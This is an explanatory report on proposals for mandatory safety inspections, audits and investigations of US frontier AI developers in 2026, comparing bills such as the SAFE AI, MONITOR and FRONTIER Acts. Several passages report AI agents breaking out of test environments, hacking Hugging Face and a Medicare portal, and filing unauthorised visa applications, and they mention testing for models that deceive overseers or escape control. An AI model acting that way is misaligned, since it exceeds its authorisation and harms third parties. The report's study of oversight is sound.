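# Mandatory safety inspections and government investigations of AI developers

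## What inspecting and investigating AI developers would mean

In a safety inspection of an AI developer, someone with a right to inspect checks whether the company, or a model it has trained, meets a requirement. In a government investigation, officials try to find out what happened and why after something has gone wrong. Governments do both in many other industries. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with test dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. In November 2026 the Associated Press compared that work with the government's testing of AI models in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* and found the two very different.

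As of December 2026, no federal statute requires developers to pass an inspection before releasing a model, and Congress has not given any agency the specific job of investigating AI failures. The federal government tests models by agreement with the companies, and a few states have passed disclosure laws. Several bills and drafts are before Congress.

### Terms

A developer is the company that trains a model, not the businesses that build products on it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that models lose this status as better ones arrive. It counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders. Companies need to know in advance whether a law applies to them, so legislators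 rely instead on measurable criteria, such as the computing power used to train a model, the cost of training, or the developer's revenue.

External deployment is the release of an AI model to customers or the public. Internal deployment is use inside the developer's own company, where a model may write code or run experiments for months before any outsider uses it. A rule that applies only at release does not cover that period. It also would not have covered a series of attacks on business and government websites in 2026, which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) made during tests of their hacking ability, as Jefferson Public Radio reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

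Debates also conflate evaluation, inspection, audit, approval and investigation. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. It produces a finding, such as that the model can exploit a certain kind of software flaw, but doesn't by itself determine whether the model passes or fails. An inspection also needs a requirement to measure against and a right of access. If the company can turn the testers away, they are doing an evaluation, even if they are government officials.

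An audit is a check by a private outside organisation, which some laws and bills call an independent verification organisation. Auditors may examine practices as well as models, and may check, for example, whether staff followed the company's safety framework, the document that sets out which risks the company tests for and what it does at each level of risk. Under approval, or licensing, a developer may not deploy a model without the government's permission. The government can base its decision on inspections, audits or paperwork alone, and it can inspect without having the power to approve models. An investigation starts after a failure, and the investigators may or may not also impose penalties.

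A single bill can contain most of these. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, combines audits, continuing safety assessments and incident reports with an emergency power to suspend a model, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A legislator could support the audits but oppose the suspension power without contradiction.

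### The American and British testing bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, tests AI for the US government. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI. Congress has never given it permanent legal standing.

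According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center reaches voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors in foreign adversaries' models. Because it also works to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments, it is in part an advocate for the industry it tests.

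On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none, so testers can measure what a model can do rather than how often it refuses. The agreements also provide for assessment after release and testing in classified settings. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so all five leading American labs were taking part, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

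The center does this on $10 million a year. In April 2026 it lost a new director within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The Associated Press found that it had also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task, including a harmful one. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would start answering to the president's science and cyber advisers. Critics fear the change will expose the center's findings to political influence, while others expect it to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

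Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. UK AISI tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether they could escape human control, and how easily users can break their safeguards. It has also run joint tests with CAISI. Developers voluntarily give both bodies access to unreleased models, and neither body can order a company to submit a model or withhold one from release.

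### The steps of a safety regime, and one model's path through them

The designers of a safety regime, whether for drugs, aeroplanes or AI models, have to settle the same eight issues, roughly in the order they arise for a product.

| Step | What the regime must settle | Position for a new US frontier model, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which developers and models the rules reach | Thresholds in state law; federal criteria secret |
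| Standard | What the model or company must satisfy | The developer's own framework, under state law; no binding federal standard |
| Inspection | Who checks | Voluntary |
| Decision | Who permits deployment | The developer, under informal federal pressure |
| Monitoring | Who watches after release | Voluntary |
| Reporting | Which failures the developer must disclose | State law for the gravest; a federal demand with no stated penalty |
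| Investigation | Who finds out what happened | No dedicated body |
| Correction | Who can order a fix or a withdrawal | No dedicated power; the government has used export controls |

A hypothetical company in San Francisco has just trained Heron, a general-purpose model stronger than any on sale. The training run and the company's revenue are large enough that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) applies to the company. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) lists that law and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, among the state laws that a Trump administration campaign against "onerous" AI rules might target.

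Federal coverage is harder to establish. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. It also set up a framework under which a developer may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies as covered (Reddy, 2026, *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner (2026) listed the choice of covered models in *The Many Open Questions* as something outsiders still could not determine.

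Secrecy on this point is avoidable. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that American export rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Heron's developer could check itself against such a threshold.

No federal standard binds a covered company, and CAISI's guidance is advisory. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each developer writes its own, so two companies with equally dangerous models may hold them to different limits.

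Inspection depends on the company's consent. The company would probably give CAISI early access, and under the June order the government may have the model for up to 30 days before release, but no statute obliges the company to agree to either. It may also have signed the voluntary accord that Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies concluded in September. On December 3 the White House met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and announced dates for carrying out the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. California has passed one law setting standards for such auditors and another creating a registry of evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom left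 it to a group of experts to consider whether to require embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work within a developer with access close to an employee's.

Heron's developer can legally release it without government approval, but it would be rash to launch without asking. A clause in the June order rules out reading it as a licensing or preclearance requirement, and lawyers writing for Just Security argue that the president could not have imposed one without a statute. But on June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, which made them unavailable to the public for 19 days. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to, and launched the model broadly in July after the administration gave the go-ahead. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing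 in all but name. The center is a firm critic of the administration, but OpenAI's own account of the launch supports its view that these requests carry weight.

CAISI may keep testing Heron after release if the agreement provides for it, but the methods are immature. In March, NIST (2026) published the results of three workshops and a literature review on monitoring AI systems in use, which included repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident tracking. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent testing, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking is correct will miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking.

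Suppose a Heron agent breaks into another company's server during an internal test. Reporting the incident is different from sharing safety lessons with other companies. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body, and sharing as continuous and running in several directions. SB 53 requires developers to notify the state only of incidents serious enough to meet its definition, and a break-in that injures nobody may not qualify.

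The federal government made its own demand in October, after Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. The White House's AI task force declared that notifying the government of such incidents and remedying them was a national security obligation (Curi, Caputo and Fried 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The declaration included no enforcement mechanism or penalty (Aydogan 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Most companies will probably comply while the White House is watching, but it is unclear what would happen to one that did not.

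Nobody has the specific duty to find out why Heron did it. Prosecutors can pursue a crime and the victim can sue, but no agency exists to secure the logs, question the engineers and publish the cause. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has argued that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and that government needs the ability to investigate serious incidents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House plans to assess the causes of failures, but a caucus is an informal group of members and cannot issue subpoenas. In practice the public would depend on the developer's own account, or on that of an outside evaluator the developer chose to let in.

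The company would also be responsible for correcting the problem, and could patch, restrict or withdraw Heron. If it refused, the government could again use export controls, which Congress wrote for trade with foreign countries. Members of Congress have proposed powers designed for AI. One bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

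### Why demand rose in 2026, and the three positions

Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking ability led to the June order. Incidents followed, most importantly the July attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in September the companies' leaders accepted outside auditors. In an AP-NORC poll that month, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In one exit poll at the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure combines fear of rogue models with anger about electricity bills. A Carnegie Endowment survey in the spring is more relevant to inspection. It found that roughly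 three in four Californians wanted the government to require testing of advanced models.

There are three main positions. Supporters of government approval want public officials to test the most powerful models and be able to block their release, which Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would allow in different ways. Supporters of supervised auditing want private organisations to do the checking under rules the government sets and enforces. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, for example, wants audits for every frontier developer. Others prefer disclosure and voluntary checks, with legal action after harm occurs. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has published an argument that standards should develop from practice because licensing would come to protect the leading companies from competition. Some proposals combine these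 approaches. The Center for American Progress proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

Much of the disagreement is about what inspection can accomplish. Requiring approval before release makes sense only if tests at that point can show whether a model is safe. Some critics instead ask why inspectors should wait for release when developers use their models internally first. How well auditing works depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors, and any inspector needs a standard to apply. People who would act only after harm occurs are most concerned about cost and delay, and doubt that inspections reduce harm enough to justify the cost and delay. They still need to know what happened when a model fails, which raises the questions of which incidents a developer must report, what investigators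 may demand, and whether the people looking for causes should work separately from those who punish. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models added a dispute over what should limit the government's power to stop a model.

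## The case for government testing and approval before release

Under the rules in force in December 2026, a company that trains a frontier model sets the model's limits and judges whether the model has stayed within them. Supporters of government approval want to end that arrangement. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," said Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, when her office published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She complained that the companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies.

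Taken literally, Jacobs's claim is too strong. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal safety agency checks samples once the cars are on sale. But the government writes the standards those cars must meet, and no federal body does the same for frontier models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a September letter asking the Senate to let the government, instead of the companies, set binding standards. The signatories also asked for mandatory independent audits of models before both internal and external deployment, but they did not ask for public officials to do the auditing.

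### Why the developer should not decide alone

A developer earns revenue by releasing a model early, but much of the harm from a bad release falls on people who aren't its customers. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in the tests that led OpenAI's agents to attack it in July 2026. Lawsuits can make the developer pay for some of this harm, but a large enough disaster would cause more damage than any company could pay for.

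Competition makes this worse. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, said in October that there was "just too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary safeguards to hold, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that stops for three months to fix a dangerous flaw may lose customers to a rival that doesn't stop, so even managers who want to be careful have a reason to hurry. A rule that binds every American developer would remove this pressure among American companies but not the pressure from abroad, and Schiff described the problem as global.

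Supporters also cite past failures by Congress to regulate technology companies. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, gave social media and foreign interference online as examples. Senator Elizabeth Warren drew a similar lesson in December from a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, the Associated Press reported. That case concerns the possible diversion of chips to China, so it is weak evidence about how AI companies test models. The incidents of summer 2026 are better evidence because they happened inside the companies' own testing programmes.

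These arguments support a binding rule, but they don't yet show that government employees should do the testing, since a law could instead require every developer to hire a private auditor. The usual further reason given for government testing is secrecy. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. If a model gives a tester instructions for a weapon, for example, somebody has to judge whether they would work, and for some weapons that takes classified knowledge.

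The clearance argument is sound, but it applies only to tests whose answers are state secrets. Private evaluators already test whether models deceive their overseers or work around restrictions, and they do so without classified material. The government also routinely clears private contractors. The argument therefore shows that officials must control who takes part in some tests, but it does not establish who should run the others.

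Gottheimer's point about capacity is harder to accept given CAISI's small budget and turnover of directors. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, makes the point better. It criticises an OpenAI plan for federal rules that would rely on private assessors, who do not yet exist. With only about five frontier developers to assess, it argues, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. One well-funded office could handle five companies, but if the number grew to fifty, private assessors might do better.

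### The SAFE AI Act draft

The fullest version of this position is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. Jacobs published an outline on November 19, 2026 with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and the three released a discussion draft in early December. Sponsors circulate a discussion draft for comment before introducing a bill, so details may change. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared it with the other main proposals and judged it the strongest.

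Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside the company while its engineers trained Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants. They would test the model before the company's own staff began using it and again before customers could. The first test would cover internal deployment, which a rule covering only public release would miss.

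Heron would have to meet government safety standards as well as its developer's own framework, which is what California's SB 53 relies on. If Heron seemed unacceptably dangerous, the Secretary of Commerce could block its release. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. If a Heron agent broke into a stranger's server, the server's owner would have a claim against the developer.

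The sponsors also included a separate emergency power, which Jacobs describes as "targeted", for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Unlike the ordinary power to block, it doesn't depend on a working system of tests and standards, and the Secretary would have it almost at once.

Maloy has explained the proposal in less alarmed terms than Jacobs, saying that companies building the most powerful systems "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use. She also said the bill leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. States could go further than the federal rules, which Jacobs calls "a floor – not a ceiling".

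### Limits on the pace of development

Part of the draft goes beyond the inspections used in other industries. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models grow in capability, or limit the inputs to their development. It could also require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, in which models design and train their successors with no person directing the work. They call the draft the first bill to deal directly with that possibility, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

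A limit on computing power would be easier for an inspector to check than a limit on capability growth. A company can meter the computing power it uses, and an evaluator can compare the reading with the limit. A limit on capability growth needs an agreed measure of capability, and developers can usually raise or lower a model's score on any single test by choosing what to train it on. The oversight requirement falls between the two in difficulty. An evaluator embedded at the company could see whether engineers read the code their models write or approve it unread, but someone outside would have to rely on what the company reported.

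The argument for putting this power in a safety law is that if models begin to improve their successors quickly, reviewing each finished model may come too late, because the next one will already be in training when inspectors start on the last. The argument against is that CAISI would be setting the speed of a whole industry, with large effects on companies that had broken no rule. A finding that capabilities in general are growing too fast would also be much harder to prove or dispute in court than a finding that one model failed a test.

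### The eighteen-month wait

Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If the bill became law in June 2027, the main duties would begin in December 2028. If the 18 months had started in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, they would end in October 2027, and the attack on Hugging Face and the shutdown of Anthropic's models would both have happened before the measures took effect. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem.

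Still, the government needs the wait to hire evaluators, write standards and find secure places to work before it can inspect anybody. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out the risk of requiring tests without that capacity when it examined OpenAI's plan. The plan would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release one if the evaluation ran past a deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only as far as CAISI had the people and tools to keep up. Congress could shorten the SAFE AI Act's wait by paying for the staff now, before the legal duties begin, but it would not gain much by moving the date alone.

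### Other ways to divide testing from approval

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It is a full licensing law, since no developer could release an advanced model without approval. But independent verification organisations would do the testing, and the government would decide based on their results. The office in charge would need fewer technical staff than under the SAFE AI Act, but its decisions would depend on the quality of the auditors' work. An official who has never worked with the model would struggle to notice that an auditor had asked the wrong questions.

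The two proposals also differ in what happens when the government does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a model without approval stays off the market, so a slow office delays every release. Under the SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the Secretary can block a model, but it can be released if the Secretary doesn't act. Medicine regulators have struggled for decades with the same choice and with deadlines meant to limit delays.

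Unlike the June executive order, the American AI Security Act would make government review compulsory. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill on November 10, 2026. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying it after substantial changes. The developer would also hand over information on training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more. According to MeriTalk, the developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

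Giving the review to the NSA would solve the clearance problem. The agency also has more skilled hackers than any civilian regulator could hire. However, the review would cover capabilities that enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but not the risk of models escaping their developers' control. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it would get the first look at tools it might want to use itself. Outsiders would have little chance to check its reasons for clearing or delaying a model.

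Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed licensing both AI companies and their high-risk systems. Her National AI Charter Act, released as a framework on October 1 but not introduced as a bill, would require every AI company to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years. High-risk systems would have to demonstrate safety in isolated government facilities and win federal approval before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Executives would sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury.

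Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the framework, arguing that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have long had to meet public terms, "and AI companies should be no different". The bank comparison holds only in part. An official, the Comptroller of the Currency, grants national bank charters, whereas Jayapal would have Congress approve each AI company worth $1 billion or more, which would put a safety judgment to a vote. The framework also contains many provisions unrelated to testing, including union seats on boards and a ban on owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, and someone could reject all of these while accepting Jayapal's argument for testing. Saxena (2026) reported in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* that Jayapal confirmed Amazon would have to sell either its AI infrastructure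 or its AI systems.

| Proposal | Status, December 2026 | Who tests | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, House | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary can block |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced, Senate | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced, House | NSA | Developer must generally follow recommendations; may release if the government misses its deadline |
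| National AI Charter Act | Framework only | Government facilities | Approval for high-risk systems, plus a company charter |

Proposals for government testing predate the incidents of 2026. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory testing by the Energy Department for developers above a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. One stated purpose of their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* was to give Congress evidence for later rules. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 combines continuous testing by government and independent experts with audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders would go further, making companies suspend advanced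 development until regulators had set safety requirements and permanently banning superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

Any bill that does not pass by early January 2027 lapses with the current Congress. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That is 31 House votes and 11 Senate votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act therefore matters more than one vote usually would, because an override would need Republican votes.

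### China's review before release

China already reviews AI services before the public can use them. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023. A company offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. This is formally a filing, but it works as an approval because companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch a service publicly.

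The company does much of the testing itself or hires someone to do it. It submits the results with its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, and regulators run their own checks. A technical standard published in February 2024 requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The 5% limit discourages companies from passing by making the model useless. A revised version of the standard became a national standard in November 2025.

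The CAC reported that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. It publishes the names of services that pass but not of those that fail, so outsiders cannot work out how often it refuses.

Most of the 31 risks concern content. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as material that undermines the state, and the others include discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of personal rights. The 2024 standard listed models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and the use of models to make malware or biological and chemical weapons, as matters for companies to watch, but it set no test or pass mark for them. A 90% pass mark is tolerable for offensive remarks but not for instructions on building a weapon, where one correct answer in a thousand could be too many.

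The Chinese system is good evidence that a government can review several hundred services a year without stopping an industry, but poor evidence that officials can detect dangerous capabilities. A bank of questions with known bad answers is much easier to standardise than a test of what an agent might do over several days. The Measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so the review does not cover the internal deployment that the SAFE AI Act's sponsors want tested first.

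## The case for independent auditors supervised by government

Supporters of supervised auditing would keep the MONITOR Act's private testers but drop its requirement that developers get approval before releasing a model. Officials would license the auditors, read their reports and fine companies that deny the auditors access. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose House district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that outside audits already appealed to both the large developers and the safety advocates.

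### Why private auditors

Few people can test a frontier model well, and the developers compete hard to hire them. A federal agency must hire on pay scales set by Congress, while an auditing firm can pay market rates. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, relies on this argument. Her office wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions* about an early draft that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

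The same draft would have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the usual federal scale, so Congress could remove much of the disadvantage. Protecting an agency from politics would be harder. CAISI lost two directors in 2026, and a new president could redirect its work again. A private firm with a licence and paying clients would probably be steadier.

Private auditors could also change their methods faster. Tests that Congress wrote into a statute would soon be out of date, and an agency that wrote them into regulations would have to consult the public each time it revised them. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, published in Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that licensing lets the government draw on specialists' expertise and on competition between them. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, adds that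 the government can revoke the licence of an auditor whose work fails in practice.

Competition improves auditing only if the developers who choose the auditors want good audits, and some may prefer lenient ones. Evidence from other industries on auditors' independence is mixed at best, which is why supporters place such emphasis on government licensing of auditors.

An auditor could also work for several governments at once. Most frontier developers are American, but their models affect people everywhere. Information Age reported in November that Australia's government had begun planning a crackdown after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026. An Australian regulator would struggle to place its own inspectors in San Francisco, but it could accept reports from an auditor it had licensed. The developer would then face one examination instead of several. The FRONTIER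 Act does not provide for this, and its auditors would report only to American officials.

Some supporters of government testing also see a use for auditors in the meantime. In comments on the bill published by Capitol Releases, a member of the Carnegie Endowment's technology team called federal third-party evaluation a good way to build capacity quickly and learn about companies' internal deployments.

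### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that would override state AI laws. Lori Trahan wrote that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos had persuaded her to support one, according to the Institute for Law & AI. On June 4, 2026, the two released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have required every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. It called for audits every six months and gave auditors full access, Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

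The sponsors split up the draft because as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They put the safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and introduced it in July after seven weeks of comments. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November.

The July bill moved licensing from CAISI to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and replaced the single revenue threshold with three tiers. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* pointed out that under the June draft, a well-funded company with no revenue could have trained frontier models without having to report to anyone. The lowest tier in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, has no revenue test.

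| Tier | Who belongs to it | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None, but must publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Annual audit of whether it follows its safety framework |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | The annual audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed auditor |

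The essay puts about five companies in the top tier. The new thresholds narrow the gap, but a company that had spent $5 billion on AI and sold nothing would still be in the lowest tier, with no outside audit. The Under Secretary could raise any of the thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods let companies build dangerous models with less than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to amend the law.

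### How the audits would work

The bill provides for two checks with different purposes. One is an annual audit, in which an outside firm determines whether the developer followed its safety framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass easily. The firm doesn't need a federal licence, but it must be competent in the safety of frontier models, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result.

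The licensed auditor judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that it will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This test gives the auditor a lot of discretion because there is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk.

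To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would keep its methods current and how it would check that a company had fixed a problem. It would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It could subcontract specialised work, such as testing for biological weapons risks, but would remain responsible for the result. A small auditor could therefore take on a large client without hiring every kind of expert.

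If Heron's developer were in the top tier, it would have to show its auditor unredacted records and systems on request and make its staff available. It could impose reasonable security rules to protect trade secrets, but the auditor's report would have to describe any material limits on access, so officials would learn what the auditor could not examine. The review would cover the developer's own use of Heron as well as the version it sold.

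At least every six months, the auditor would send its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, which would leave the company less room to negotiate over unfavorable findings. The company would have 14 days to say what it would fix, and the auditor would have another seven to judge whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would send the Under Secretary the auditor's opinion and publish a redacted copy of the report. Officials could read the original and decide whether the company had redacted too much.

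The auditor would also have duties between reports. If a new capability in Heron made an earlier favourable finding wrong, the auditor would have seven days to tell the government. If the auditor concluded that Heron posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, including after a serious incident, which would be the government's quickest way to get a qualified outsider into the company.

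These powers would give the auditor considerable access but would not let it stop a release. If the auditor reported that Heron's safeguards were inadequate but the danger was not imminent, the company could launch Heron the next day. The company would face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to respond to the report, or breaking its own framework, but the bill sets no penalty for an unfavorable assessment in itself. The Under Secretary's regulations might require some corrections. Hashim and colleagues called FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it has no binding federal safety standards.

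### What would keep the auditors honest

The government would have to revoke an auditor's licence if it lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, the auditor could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

This gives auditors a strong reason to put their warnings in writing. It may also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, and officials would then have to work out which warnings mattered.

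The bill makes licensed auditors immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, even if they were careless, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity is probably there because few firms would audit a model that might do billions of dollars of damage if they could be held liable for it. But it leaves the threat of losing their licence as the main check on auditors. With perhaps five clients in the market, there may be only a handful of auditors, and revoking one licence could leave a developer with nobody qualified to audit it. Officials might therefore hesitate to revoke one. The bill asks the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many auditors there are and how independent they are.

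Employees are another check, because an auditor may not know which records to ask for. The June draft would have protected whistleblowers from retaliation. The July bill gave them no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. This omission matters more with private auditors than it might with government inspectors, because a private auditor depends on the company for both its fee and its information.

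The bill's licensing system would also be slow to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year after the first auditor with spare capacity received a licence. Together these periods come to 18 months, not counting the time to process an application, so the wait would be at least as long as under the SAFE AI Act. Annual compliance audits would begin sooner, within a year of enactment. If private firms can hire faster than the government, this timetable does not take advantage of it.

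### The fight over state laws

Much of the argument over the bill has concerned its effect on state law. The June draft would have overridden state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, but only for three years. The July bill would have overridden less state law, but with no expiry date. Under it, states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting, but could still regulate how people and businesses used AI. The bill was aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office.

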